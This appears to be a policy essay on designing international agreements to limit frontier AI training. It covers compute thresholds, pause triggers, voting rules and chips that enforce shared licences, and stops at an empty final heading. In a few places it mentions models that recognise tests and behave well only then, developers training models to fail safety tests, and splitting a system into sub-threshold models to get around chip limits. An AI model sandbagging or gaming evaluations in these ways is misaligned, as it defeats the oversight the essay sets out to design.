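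The treaty draft also prohibits clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. By its figures, 16 H100s take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP. An H100 can perform about $2 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so at half speed

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 604{,}800 \approx 9.7 \times 10^{21}$$

operations take a week, and the figure is correct. It is somewhat pessimistic for a developer who uses 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the maximum speed. At 40 percent of that speed, the same chips need about 18 days.

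| Limit | 16 H100 chips | The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{22}$ FLOP | 7 days | 4 minutes |
| $10^{23}$ FLOP | 72 days | 42 minutes |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 2 years | 7 hours |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | about 2,000 years | 9.5 months |

The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore pass $10^{22}$ FLOP in just over a week without anyone noticing, so the approval rule relies on such owners being honest. The prohibition above $10^{24}$ FLOP is harder to break, because the same cluster would have to run for two years to exceed that limit.

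Better algorithms weaken both limits. The earlier example, in which the computation needed for the same result falls to a third each year, matches an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. To keep the permitted capability constant, members would have to lower a limit $C$ to $C / 3^t$ after $t$ years. A limit of $10^{24}$ would fall to the approval threshold of $10^{22}$ after 4.2 years. After ten years, a single H100 could reach the limit in under five hours. At this rate, the thousandfold difference between the two proposals equals a little over six years of algorithmic progress.

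Members could write a yearly cut into the agreement, so that a country that wanted to train more could not block it by refusing to negotiate. But training efficiency doesn't improve at a steady rate. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' worth of progress in one step. A schedule of cuts therefore needs an emergency review as well. The draft also restricts research into more efficient methods.

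### Capability and incident triggers

Governments could avoid much of this trouble by tying a pause to what a model can do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives examples such as an AI system that can replicate itself, carry out cyberattacks at a certain level or do a large share of today's intellectual work without human help. Rules like these would target the danger itself, and members might never need to relax them. But the capabilities are hard to define. Nobody has yet written a capability test that holds up when a developer tries to get around it, and members may disagree about which abilities are too valuable to prohibit.

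Computation is easier for outsiders to measure, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a reason to base verification on it. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* points out that a central regulator without inside information can set only coarse rules such as compute caps. More detailed rules need access to companies' research, and a rival state may be unwilling to give that access.

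A capability trigger also comes later, although members can reduce the delay by testing at set points during training. If they find a dangerous ability only at the end, they have to control the model's use as well as further training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more intrusive measures.

Incidents convince the public more than other evidence does, but some harm has usually happened by the time there is an incident to point to. "Any serious AI incident" is also a poor trigger. Finke cites a repository that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, about one a day, and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. Members would need a severity threshold and a way to decide whether the AI, its user or its maker was responsible. Someone who wanted to stop training, including a rival that had fallen behind, might stage an incident.

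Members could instead use an estimate of risk and slow down whenever it rose above a ceiling. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models what happens if a leading country adopts a monthly ceiling while its rival keeps racing. The leader's own risk of catastrophe falls, but the global risk rises because the ceiling delays the leader mostly late in development, when its rival can catch up with highly capable models of its own. A risk ceiling is therefore a poor rule for one country to adopt alone.

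Members will probably need several kinds of trigger with different responses. A single numerical threshold is easier to agree on, but it will either stop many harmless runs or miss some dangerous ones. The amount of computation planned for a run can determine whether it needs approval and testing, and test results can trigger a pause. An incident can trigger an immediate review and a short halt to similar runs while investigators find out what happened.

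### Conditions for lifting a limit

Existing treaties offer little guidance on when a pause should end. Finke reviewed arms control and environmental agreements, including START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found that none specified what its parties would have to achieve before the treaty could end. They mainly set out what happens if a state wants to leave before the treaty's purpose is achieved.

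Finke considers an agreement among the NATO countries and China to cap the computation used in each training run. The parties would raise the cap in steps as they met conditions for relaxing it. Finke assumes that they would have no technical means of blocking one another's runs, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke graded seven types of relaxation condition on four criteria. A good condition would be accurate, meaning that it holds only when the danger has been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it only on paper. Members should be able to verify it without ambiguity. It should preserve their sovereignty by leaving a plausible way out if their view of the risks changes. It also helps if earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

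| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the limit has no planned end | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events that justify withdrawal | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
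| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

(For an agreement without any condition, the paper's text rates precedent as low, although its table has medium.)

Several conditions for lifting a limit on training could work against their purpose. With a fixed end date, developers can stockpile chips and plan large runs for the day after, and lobbyists know when to press governments not to renew. Years without incidents might show only that today's models are safe, which is weak evidence about more capable ones. If the limit ends only when a particular country joins a global project, that country can keep everyone else under the limit by staying out.

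Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to withstand the effects of AI. It is the most accurate condition but the hardest to define. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting their limits when, among other things, alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) has succeeded for years and experts agree that its methods work. Two governments could easily disagree about whether four years of mixed results met that standard.

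A more exact test can also mislead. Finke describes paid testers who spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on single test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If the condition for relaxing the limit had been that no paid tester could do this, the members would have raised the limit based on a result that public testing soon overturned.

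Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking changes which type scores highest. If low, medium and high grades score 1, 2 and 3 points and all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit comes first among the six fully graded types, with 9 points. If accuracy counts four times, sovereignty three times, verifiability twice and precedent once, preparedness comes first with 23 points and the time limit gets 19. Finke justifies the ranking by assuming that the parties fear AI as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fear it less would give accuracy less weight, so parties that disagree about the danger would also disagree about how a pause should end.

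The paper recommends limits that would last five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they couldn't agree by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

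This borrows from the 1985 Vienna Convention, whose parties committed to research on the ozone layer before agreeing on any binding cuts. Finke reverses the order, putting restrictions before research into the conditions, because AI moves much faster. The parties would also have several years of evidence about how the restrictions affected safety research.

Finke's plan is weakest at the end of the fifth year. Extending the limit requires agreement, so a government that wants to resume training can reject every proposed condition and wait for the limit to expire. Scher and colleagues also doubt that five years would be enough to solve alignment, and would prefer an agreement that can last for decades. Keeping the existing limit in force during a deadlock would make Finke's plan safer, but fewer governments would sign it.

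### A schedule with dates

The best-known dated schedule is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. In announcing *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project called the scenario a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

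In Gan's summary of the schedule, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, both sides declare their computing power, and training takes place only in data centres that inspectors audit. *A short summary of AI 2040* also describes an earlier stop, in which all new training runs halt until the two countries have negotiated a joint regime, and then resume under it.

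Both governments can easily tell when an agreed date has arrived, and companies can plan around it. But if AI reached the level of top experts in 2032, a pause that began in 2035 would be three years late. Forethought addresses this problem by combining a date with an event in its proposed interim treaty. Members would replace the treaty within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived.

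The restart in 2040 assumes that alignment research succeeds. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that the pause could continue indefinitely if researchers had not solved alignment. An actual agreement would need to define what counts as success before the pause could be relaxed, and Plan A's schedule does not include such a definition.

A five-year pause may also be hard to sustain. In Gan's main example, voluntary cooperation lasts until about month 19, because growing computing power would let a secret programme catch up ever faster. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to nearly 32 months, still well short of five years. Gan calls the numbers illustrative and assumes that computing power doubles every six months. At that rate, developers would have about a thousand times as much in 2040 as in 2035. The restart would need limits on how quickly training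 runs grow as well as a starting date, or the first new runs could be far larger than any that safety researchers had studied.

Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that Plan A's writers give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. For an agreement reached in 2029, those ten years would end before the restart.

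### Rewriting a vague trigger

Plan A describes a dispute that an advance agreement could have narrowed. In a passage quoted in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. The method could be very valuable, but a model might pick up dangerous abilities after passing its safety tests. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other on the phone until Xi agrees to a ban that binds both countries. The general rule in the scenario is to ban practices "generally agreed to be unsafe by a majority of nations (weighted by bargaining clout)".

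*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would hesitate to join a deal that left such disputes to be settled by threats. It also argues that, without a signal as clear as a missile launch, they would have to rely on consensus among experts known for disagreeing. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose. He thought openness about research and the threat of mutual damage would improve on the present situation even without more rules, and he invited better proposals.

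Suppose the text said only that members must suspend training methods that are "generally agreed to be unsafe". Washington puts the chance that continual learning leads to a catastrophe at 10 percent, and Beijing puts it at 1 percent. Washington would read the text as requiring a ban at once, and Beijing would read it as requiring nothing. Before any company had developed the method, they could have agreed on this instead:

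- **Trigger:** A model that learns in use is tested on 200 hazardous tasks before release and again 30 days later, and it passes at least 20 more tasks the second time.
- **Evidence:** Only results from a joint team count, working at the developer's site with tasks that the developer has not seen.
- **Judge:** Three testers, one from each government and one from a third country, report the two totals within ten days. They give no opinion on whether the model is dangerous. If the developer refuses access, the trigger counts as met.
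- **Response:** Within three days of the report, both countries stop using the method in released models and in training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP. Other training continues.
- **Relaxation condition:** The suspension ends when a corrected model gains fewer than 20 tasks in a new 30-day test, or after six months unless the members extend it.

If a model passes 40 tasks at first and 70 a month later, both governments can see that the increase of 30 exceeds the margin of 20. The suspension can start even if they disagree about what the increase means for human survival. The margin also protects developers from a suspension caused by chance. If the model's true success rate stayed at 20 percent and the tasks were independent, an increase of 20 or more would occur in less than 1 percent of tests, while an increase of five or more would occur in over a quarter of them.

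The six-month limit makes the rule easier for Beijing to accept. Suppose both governments value a catastrophe at −100 and each month of suspension at −0.1, and expect the suspension to remove the danger. Without a suspension, Washington expects a loss of 10 because it puts the risk at 10 percent, and Beijing expects a loss of 1 because it puts the risk at 1 percent. Both would accept a six-month suspension, which means a loss of 0.6, but only Washington would accept a two-year suspension, which means a loss of 2.4. A government that put the risk at 0.1 percent would reject even six months, however well the rule was worded.

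Both governments will still bargain over the rewritten trigger's list of tasks and its margin, but they will do so before they know whose model is at stake. A model could also be dangerous in a way that none of the 200 tasks measures. Members can add tasks as they learn more, but they will have to make a fresh decision when something unexpected happens.

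## Choosing the decision rule

For cases that no agreed trigger covers, the members need a decision rule, and a default outcome in case they can't agree.

### Five rules and their defaults

In a council of nine states, unanimity requires all nine to agree, a simple majority requires five, and a supermajority requires some number in between, such as six. Under weighted voting, some members have more votes than others, often in proportion to what they pay or how heavily they use a shared system. Under delegation, the members let an official or a technical body decide but keep some power to overrule or dismiss it.

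Deadlock favours whoever prefers the default, so the decision rule alone doesn't determine who has the advantage. The political philosopher Brian Barry illustrated this in *Political Argument* (1965) with five passengers in a railway compartment that has no sign about smoking. If they must agree unanimously on a rule, the smokers win if smoking is allowed until then, and the others win if it isn't.

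World trade law has had both defaults. Until 1995, members adopted rulings by consensus, so a country that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling. The World Trade Organization reversed the default, so members now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. But appointing appeal judges still required consensus, and the United States withheld its consent, leaving the appeal court unable to hear cases from December 2019. A losing country could then block a ruling indefinitely by appealing it.

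A simple majority of an odd number of members is the exception. If all nine members vote, at least five will be on the same side, so the default never matters. If the members delegate a decision to an official, it matters whether the official's decision stands until the members overrule it or takes effect only once they confirm it.

### The costs of deciding and of being outvoted

The standard account of how to choose a decision rule is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in which the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh two kinds of costs against each other. External costs are the harm a member expects from decisions that others take against its interests. They fall as the required number of votes rises, and reach zero at unanimity, because any member can then block a harmful proposal. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required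 number of votes, steeply near unanimity, because every member knows its consent is indispensable and can demand something in return.

The best rule minimises the total harm from bad decisions and from the bargaining needed to reach agreement, so it differs by type of decision. A council could hire inspectors by simple majority, since a bad appointment does limited harm, but require near unanimity to raise a limit on training. If it also had to approve 5 to 20 frontier runs a year unanimously, every application would give each member another chance to hold out for a concession.

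Unanimity removes external costs only if the outcome without agreement is harmless. If a rival's training run continues until every member agrees to stop it, the unanimity rule imposes an external cost on the members endangered by the run.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described a related problem in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), which compares German federalism with the European Community. If governments fail to reach a first agreement, each can still act alone. Once they run a common policy, a failure to agree on changes leaves it in force, even if most of them would no longer choose it. The Community's farm policy produced expensive surpluses for years, while governments whose farmers benefited could block reform. Changing the decision rule is also hard, because it needs the consent of members who gain from the current one. Scharpf thought unanimity could still produce good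 policies when participants look for the best solution to a shared problem instead of bargaining over their own shares, but rivals in AI will probably bargain.

A training limit left unchanged during a deadlock becomes looser in effect as algorithms improve. At the threefold yearly improvement assumed earlier, two years of deadlock would make it nine times looser, without anyone voting for the change.

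The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer offers a partial solution. Its parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to speed up cuts in chemicals they already control. That majority must include majorities of both the developing and the developed countries, and the decision binds all parties. In practice they have decided by consensus, but the voting rule may have helped them reach it, because a country that expects to lose a vote has more reason to settle than a country with a veto.

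### How often a council would be wrong

A decision rule also affects how many mistakes a council makes. Suppose each member sends one reviewer, who wrongly approves 20 percent of dangerous runs and wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe ones. If two states must both consent and their reviewers err independently, a dangerous run goes ahead only when both reviewers miss the danger, which has a probability of $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4 percent. Both reviewers approve a safe run with a probability of $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81 percent, so the council blocks 19 percent of safe runs.

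More generally, if $k$ of $n$ reviewers have to approve and each does so with probability $a$, a run passes with probability

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}a^{j}(1-a)^{n-j}.$$

The value of $a$ is 0.2 for a dangerous run and 0.9 for a safe one. The table also shows the results if a run may proceed unless the same number of reviewers vote to stop it.

| Votes required | Needs approval: dangerous run proceeds | Needs approval: safe run blocked | Proceeds unless stopped: dangerous run proceeds | Proceeds unless stopped: safe run blocked |
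|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two | 4% | 19% | 36% | 1% |
| Five of nine | 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Six of nine | 0.3% | 0.8% | 9% | Almost 0% |
| All nine | Almost 0% | 61% | 87% | Almost 0% |

When runs need approval, requiring all nine reviewers to agree almost never lets a dangerous run through, but it blocks most safe runs because one mistaken reviewer can stop them. Requiring six of nine lets through fewer dangerous runs and blocks fewer safe ones than two-party consent does. If runs instead go ahead unless reviewers block them, requiring a unanimous vote to block lets 87 percent of dangerous runs proceed.

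The best threshold depends on how the harm from wrongly continuing compares with the harm from wrongly halting. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes both for a proposed treaty against superintelligence. Wrongly continuing could cause human extinction. A government that wrongly halts gives up economic, military and medical benefits, and may fall behind states that don't sign or comply.

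If one proposed run in ten is dangerous, requiring six of nine votes is best when approving a dangerous run is between 4 and about 146 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Seven votes is best up to a ratio of about 5,250, eight up to about 190,000, and unanimity above that. Governments could therefore disagree about the rule even if they trusted the same reviewers. One that takes extinction seriously could easily arrive at a ratio above 190,000, while one that expects mainly commercial accidents would want six votes or fewer.

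### Shared mistakes and national loyalties

These figures are too optimistic because reviewers don't err independently. They would probably read the same test results from the same developer and use similar methods. A model that behaved well only because it recognised a test could mislead all nine.

Suppose the nine reviewers in effect share one judgement in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but requiring six approvals now lets through about 10 percent of dangerous runs instead of 0.3 percent, and blocks 5 percent of safe ones. Requiring unanimity would still let through 10 percent of dangerous runs and would block 36 percent of safe ones. The council would gain more by making its reviewers less alike than by requiring more votes. Some could examine the training data while others try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and at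 least one team could build its own tests without showing them to the rest.

Members can also vote out of national loyalty. If three of the nine support every run by an allied company, a dangerous run needs mistaken approval from only three of the six impartial members, and the share of that company's dangerous runs that pass rises from 0.3 percent to about 10 percent. If three members oppose every run by a rival's company, the other six must all approve, and the council blocks 47 percent of that company's safe runs. Four such opponents could block all of its runs.

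Two-party consent is harmed even more. If each government always approves its own companies' runs, only the other government's reviewer can stop a dangerous run, and the chance of approving one rises from 4 percent back to 20 percent. If that reviewer also rejects runs to hold back a competitor, no run passes.

A software experiment in *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) produced similar failures. Three parties, each with private knowledge of some of the cases, decided on changes to a shared model. When two votes were enough, a change that harmed one party passed with the votes of the two it didn't affect. When two parties wanted opposite corrections, each correction passed in turn and the model swung back and forth. Under unanimity, a mistaken party blocked the correct fix in 32 of 200 random trials. A party that reported a false value still got past everyone else's veto, because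 the false value worked better than no change.

In the simulation, the conflicts disappeared when a veto counted only if an independent test house had measured the disputed cases again. That result shows little by itself, since the simulated test house was always right. But a council could require a member that blocks a training run on safety grounds to name a test result that third-country testers can repeat. A government could still refuse for political reasons, but it would find it harder to present those reasons as a safety finding.

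### A council of two

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can adopt a proposal only if the United States and China both agree. The council sets general policy, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General to lead the Coalition Technical Body, which runs the agreement from day to day. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. What happens by default when they don't agree depends on the decision.

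| Decision | Whose agreement it needs | If the United States and China disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run large enough to require monitoring | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing | The run doesn't start |
| Exempt a type of run from the ban | The technical body, without a veto from either state | The ban stays |
| Pause a run that has begun | The technical body, without a veto from either state | The run continues |
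| Tighten a limit in an emergency | The Director-General for 30 days, then both states | The old limit returns |

Either state can therefore prevent a monitored run from starting, since its inspector can withhold approval or demand changes. This cautious default applies wherever the run would take place. A French developer would need American and Chinese signatures, but not a French one, to train a monitored model in France.

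Once training has begun, the default is for it to continue. The technical body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, but the state whose company is doing the training can veto the order. The inspectors sign only before training starts, and the draft doesn't say that they can withdraw their approval. A run is therefore easiest to stop before it starts, when people know least about it. The drafters could fix this by making each approval expire after a week, so that training would stop unless both inspectors signed again.

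Emergency changes have a similar weakness. Suppose researchers find a much more efficient training method, and the Director-General lowers a threshold on 1 March. If either government dislikes the change, it only has to wait until the end of the month for the old threshold to return. It may not even have to wait, because the draft doesn't clearly exempt emergency measures from the members' general veto.

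For large runs the lapse does limited damage, because the state that wanted the tighter limit can still refuse to sign for each new run. But the Director-General's emergency powers also cover the size of chip clusters that may operate unmonitored and the boundaries of restricted research, where the draft doesn't require a signature. If a tighter rule on small clusters lapsed, their owners could resume training without asking anyone.

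A tightening could instead remain in force until both states agreed to lift it. One government could then keep a strict limit in place for political reasons, but only if the Director-General, whom both had appointed, had proposed it. This makes the appointment, which also needs consensus, more important. If the two states couldn't agree on a successor when a four-year term ended, the post might stay empty and nobody could order an emergency change. The article on the council names no deputy, and the World Trade Organization's missing judges are a reason to add one.

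Scher and colleagues keep the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly. The council can invite other states to its debates and give them sensitive information, but those states don't vote. Each added member would bring another veto. If each member independently accepted 90 percent of proposals, a council of two would adopt 81 percent and a council of five would adopt 59 percent.

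### Votes in an "Intelsat for AGI"

Major powers will probably insist on a veto or enough votes to block changes to the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which studies chips that enforce rules set by several states, explains that without this power, a state could be outvoted by others who want to slow down the kind of chip or model used mainly by that state, perhaps to force it to share its technology. If $k$ of $n$ votes can change the rules, a state needs $n-k+1$ votes to block a change (the paper gives $n-k$, which is one too few). With 67 of 100 votes required, it would need 34. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) finds that past security agreements also tried to balance power between states according to geography and geopolitical importance.

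The joint project that Forethought calls "Intelsat for AGI" gives the United States far more than a blocking share. Votes are allocated by equity. The United States receives 52 percent, and the eight other founders together receive 15 percent. The plan reserves another 10 percent for states that stay below the training limit and refrain from aggression against members. The remaining 23 percent is for sale to other states, companies and individuals, but only states can vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, and major ones need two thirds of the votes.

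A member's share of the votes is a poor measure of its power. The lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a better one in 1965. To calculate the Banzhaf index, one lists every combination of members with enough votes to pass a decision. A member is critical to a combination if the decision would fail without that member's votes. A member's index is the number of combinations to which it is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for all members.

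On ordinary matters, the United States is the only critical member in every winning combination, so its index is 100 percent. The other members together hold 48 percent of the votes but have an index of zero.

Much therefore depends on what counts as ordinary. The draft treaty's list of major decisions includes the choice of developer, the principles the AI should follow, the release of models, enforcement and amendments. A responsible scaling policy, which would set safety conditions for the project's own development, also needs two thirds of the vote. The list doesn't include approving a member's own large training run or changing the size above which such runs need approval. Under this draft, the United States could make both decisions alone. It could allow an American company's run and refuse a British one, and the other eight founders couldn't outvote it.

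Even the two-thirds rule may not restrain it. If "vote share" means a share of the votes that members can actually cast, the total excludes equity that companies hold or that has not yet been sold, and the outcome depends on who else votes.

| Equity that carries votes | American share of the votes | Can the United States pass a major decision alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, because states buy everything on sale | 52% | No |
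| All except the 23% on sale | 52/77, or 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 52/67, or 78% | Yes |

The United States keeps a two-thirds majority as long as states outside the founding group hold no more than 11 points of voting equity. The project would sell its shares in stages, so the United States would probably have that majority at the start.

If states did buy all the equity on sale, the United States would need allies, but one group would still have no influence. If the other founders, the buyers and the states in good standing each voted as a bloc, the United States could reach two thirds with the founders (67 percent) or the buyers (75 percent), but not with the states in good standing (62 percent). Those states would earn money from their 10 percent, but their votes could never turn a losing combination into a winning one. The Banzhaf index is therefore 60 percent for the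 United States, 20 percent each for the founders and the buyers, and zero for the states in good standing.

Forethought's summary of the plan contains a stronger safeguard. It requires two thirds of the founding members, which means six of nine, to agree to any major decision as well. The draft treaty text leaves this out. With only the founders voting, the United States would then need at least five of the other eight, and 93 combinations would be enough to win. The United States is critical to all of them and each ally to 35, so the American index is

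$$\frac{93}{93 + 8 \times 35} \approx 25\%,$$

down from 100 percent without the safeguard. Each ally has about 9 percent. These figures understate American power, because the United States could still block every major decision, whereas blocking one would take four allies. The index also treats every combination as equally likely, although allies often vote together. Even so, a single missing clause decides whether the allies have any say.

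Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* acknowledges that this distribution underrepresents most of the world's people. It defends the American share by assuming that the project can't succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. The founders would also hold kill switches for the project's data centres. These switches would matter most if voting didn't protect the founders.

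### The voting rule of 1964

The original Intelsat, which built and owned a global communications satellite system, restrained its largest member more effectively. Its founding *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61 percent of the votes, Britain 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany 6.1 percent each. (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the American share as 60.1 percent, which looks like an error.) The votes reflected expected use, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below about 50.6 percent.

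Intelsat's governing committee first tried to reach unanimity. If it couldn't, a majority of the votes cast decided ordinary matters. The United States held that majority alone, but it couldn't hold a meeting alone because a quorum required the largest member's votes plus 8.5 more.

Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets and large contracts, needed the largest member's votes plus 12.5 more. Britain and France together had enough to supply these, but France and West Germany had only 12.2. If the committee had not decided within 60 days, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 for urgent matters such as launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

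This formula would close the gap in the AI plan. Under a fixed two-thirds rule, the United States can win alone whenever too few other votes count. The formula requires votes beyond the largest member's own, so the United States would always need a partner, whoever else held shares.

The 60-day rule lowered the number of votes needed to go ahead. This made sense for satellites, because delays cost money and bad decisions seldom did more harm than that. For training runs, members might lower the number only for restrictions. For example, a council of nine could require seven votes to raise or lower a limit, but let five members lower it if ten days had passed without a decision.

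Europe accepted American dominance partly because it was temporary. The 1964 agreement required members to negotiate a permanent agreement, which capped the American share at 40 percent from 1973. According to Forethought, the United States gave up later influence in return for speed and control over the early choices. Allies might not accept the same bargain for AGI, because the early choices could decide who holds power afterwards. A larger vote in ten years would give a country little influence if the project had already built superintelligence.

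### The Baruch Plan and the veto

Rivals quarrelled over a veto in 1946, when governments first tried to put atomic energy under international control. In March, a committee led by the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium and the dangerous stages of atomic production. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen to represent the United States, presented a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. He added that violators must always be punished, and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

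Andrei Gromyko answered for the Soviet Union five days later. He wanted states to begin by banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones, and he wanted to keep the veto. Most members of the United Nations sided with the United States at the time, so Moscow could expect to lose any vote on punishment. It also feared that the plan would preserve the American monopoly while inspectors examined Soviet industry.

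In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspection. That left the dispute over whether it would apply to punishment, and neither side moved further. On 30 December ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based on Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The vote achieved nothing, because the plan could not work without Soviet consent and the Soviet Union could still use its Security Council veto to block any limit on that veto. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in August 1949.

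Acheson thought the language about punishment added nothing to the plan and would almost certainly keep the Soviets from accepting it. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to confront it under any voting rule. His argument is persuasive, but the plan might have failed even without that language, because the two sides disagreed about who should disarm first, Stalin was already building a bomb, and inspection would have opened the closed Soviet Union to foreigners.

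The draft by Scher and colleagues goes to the opposite extreme, giving both Washington and Beijing a veto over nearly everything. They are more likely to sign such a treaty, but either could use its veto to keep a dangerous run going. Molotov's concession suggests a compromise. Each government could keep its veto over penalties and any increase in the limit, and give up only the power to block a pause in its own company's run while inspectors check a worrying result.

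## Sharing technical control of chips and model weights

Even if the United States gave up its veto over pausing an American company's training run, China would still depend on American officials to order the pause and on the company to obey.

Under most treaties, each state carries out joint decisions on its own territory, through its own laws, courts and police. This needs no new equipment, and officials can delay an order that would cause an accident. But the chips don't require joint approval to run. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, they would work just as well without the American and Chinese inspectors' signatures.

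Members could instead use technology to enforce joint approval, by making chips unusable or keeping a model encrypted until enough governments approve. A government that wanted to defy the others would then have to break these controls, even if it had good reason to act alone.

### How a quorum signature works

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the check a chip would make before accepting new software. The same check could protect a licence to train, for example by requiring signatures from six of nine members.

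1. Each member creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The factory stores the nine public keys in every chip.
2. The members draft a licence that names the chips, the maximum computation and an expiry date. A computer reduces the text to a hash.
3. Each member that agrees uses its private key to sign the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
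4. The chip calculates the hash again and checks the signatures. It ignores strangers and counts each member once. When it has found six valid signatures, it accepts the licence.

Nobody can alter the licence afterwards, because the signatures would no longer match its hash.

If a licence needs signatures from $k$ of $n$ members, any $n-k+1$ of them can block it, as with votes. When six of nine must sign, four can block. The system can lose $n-k$ keys and still work, which is three in this example. After three losses, all six remaining members have to sign, so each has a veto. After a fourth, no licence could be issued.

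A thief would have to steal six of the nine keys. If each key had a 5 percent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing at least six that year would be about one in a million. If one key were enough, the chance would be 37 percent.

The required number of signatures can vary with the decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for replacing all the software and a smaller majority for changing a setting within a fixed range. An update could also change the list of signatories, which would allow members to replace lost keys but would also allow six members to remove one that disagrees with them. The members could guard against this by requiring more signatures for changes to the list, or by delaying such changes for a month so that the threatened member has time to object.

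### Chips that enforce shared rules

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, describe chips that could apply decisions like these. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, has three main parts:

- A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip and its memory. If someone tries to open it, the device erases its secret keys. It can also blow tiny fuses that disable the chip permanently.
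- A guarantee processor inside the enclosure sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can inspect and encrypt the data that pass through.
- A ruleset, stored as software on that processor, determines which computations the chip may carry out.

To enforce a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, the chips would attach a record to each intermediate result showing how much computation had gone into it. Suppose three groups of chips have contributed $4 \times 10^{23}$, $3 \times 10^{23}$ and $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP to a model. The combined record shows $9 \times 10^{23}$, so the chips would block a further step of $2 \times 10^{23}$. An outside inspector would only need to learn that the total was below the limit.

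A ruleset could also require a licence for large training runs, or stop a run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. It could keep a finished model encrypted except on approved chips. A chip could prove its rough location by answering a signal from a trusted server, because a reply from farther away takes longer to arrive.

Such chips cannot enforce some other rules. If a model searches software for weaknesses, the processor cannot detect whether the user intends to repair or exploit them. A developer might train a model to do badly on the safety test, or build one large system from several smaller models that are each below the limit and pass messages to each other. Rulesets also have no effect on chips that lack the device.

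David Dalrymple originally proposed chips that would check every rule themselves and never report to an authority. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, now think this is probably infeasible for early versions. They expect inspectors would sometimes have to visit the chips, which requires a register of the chips' owners and locations.

### Why approvals have to expire

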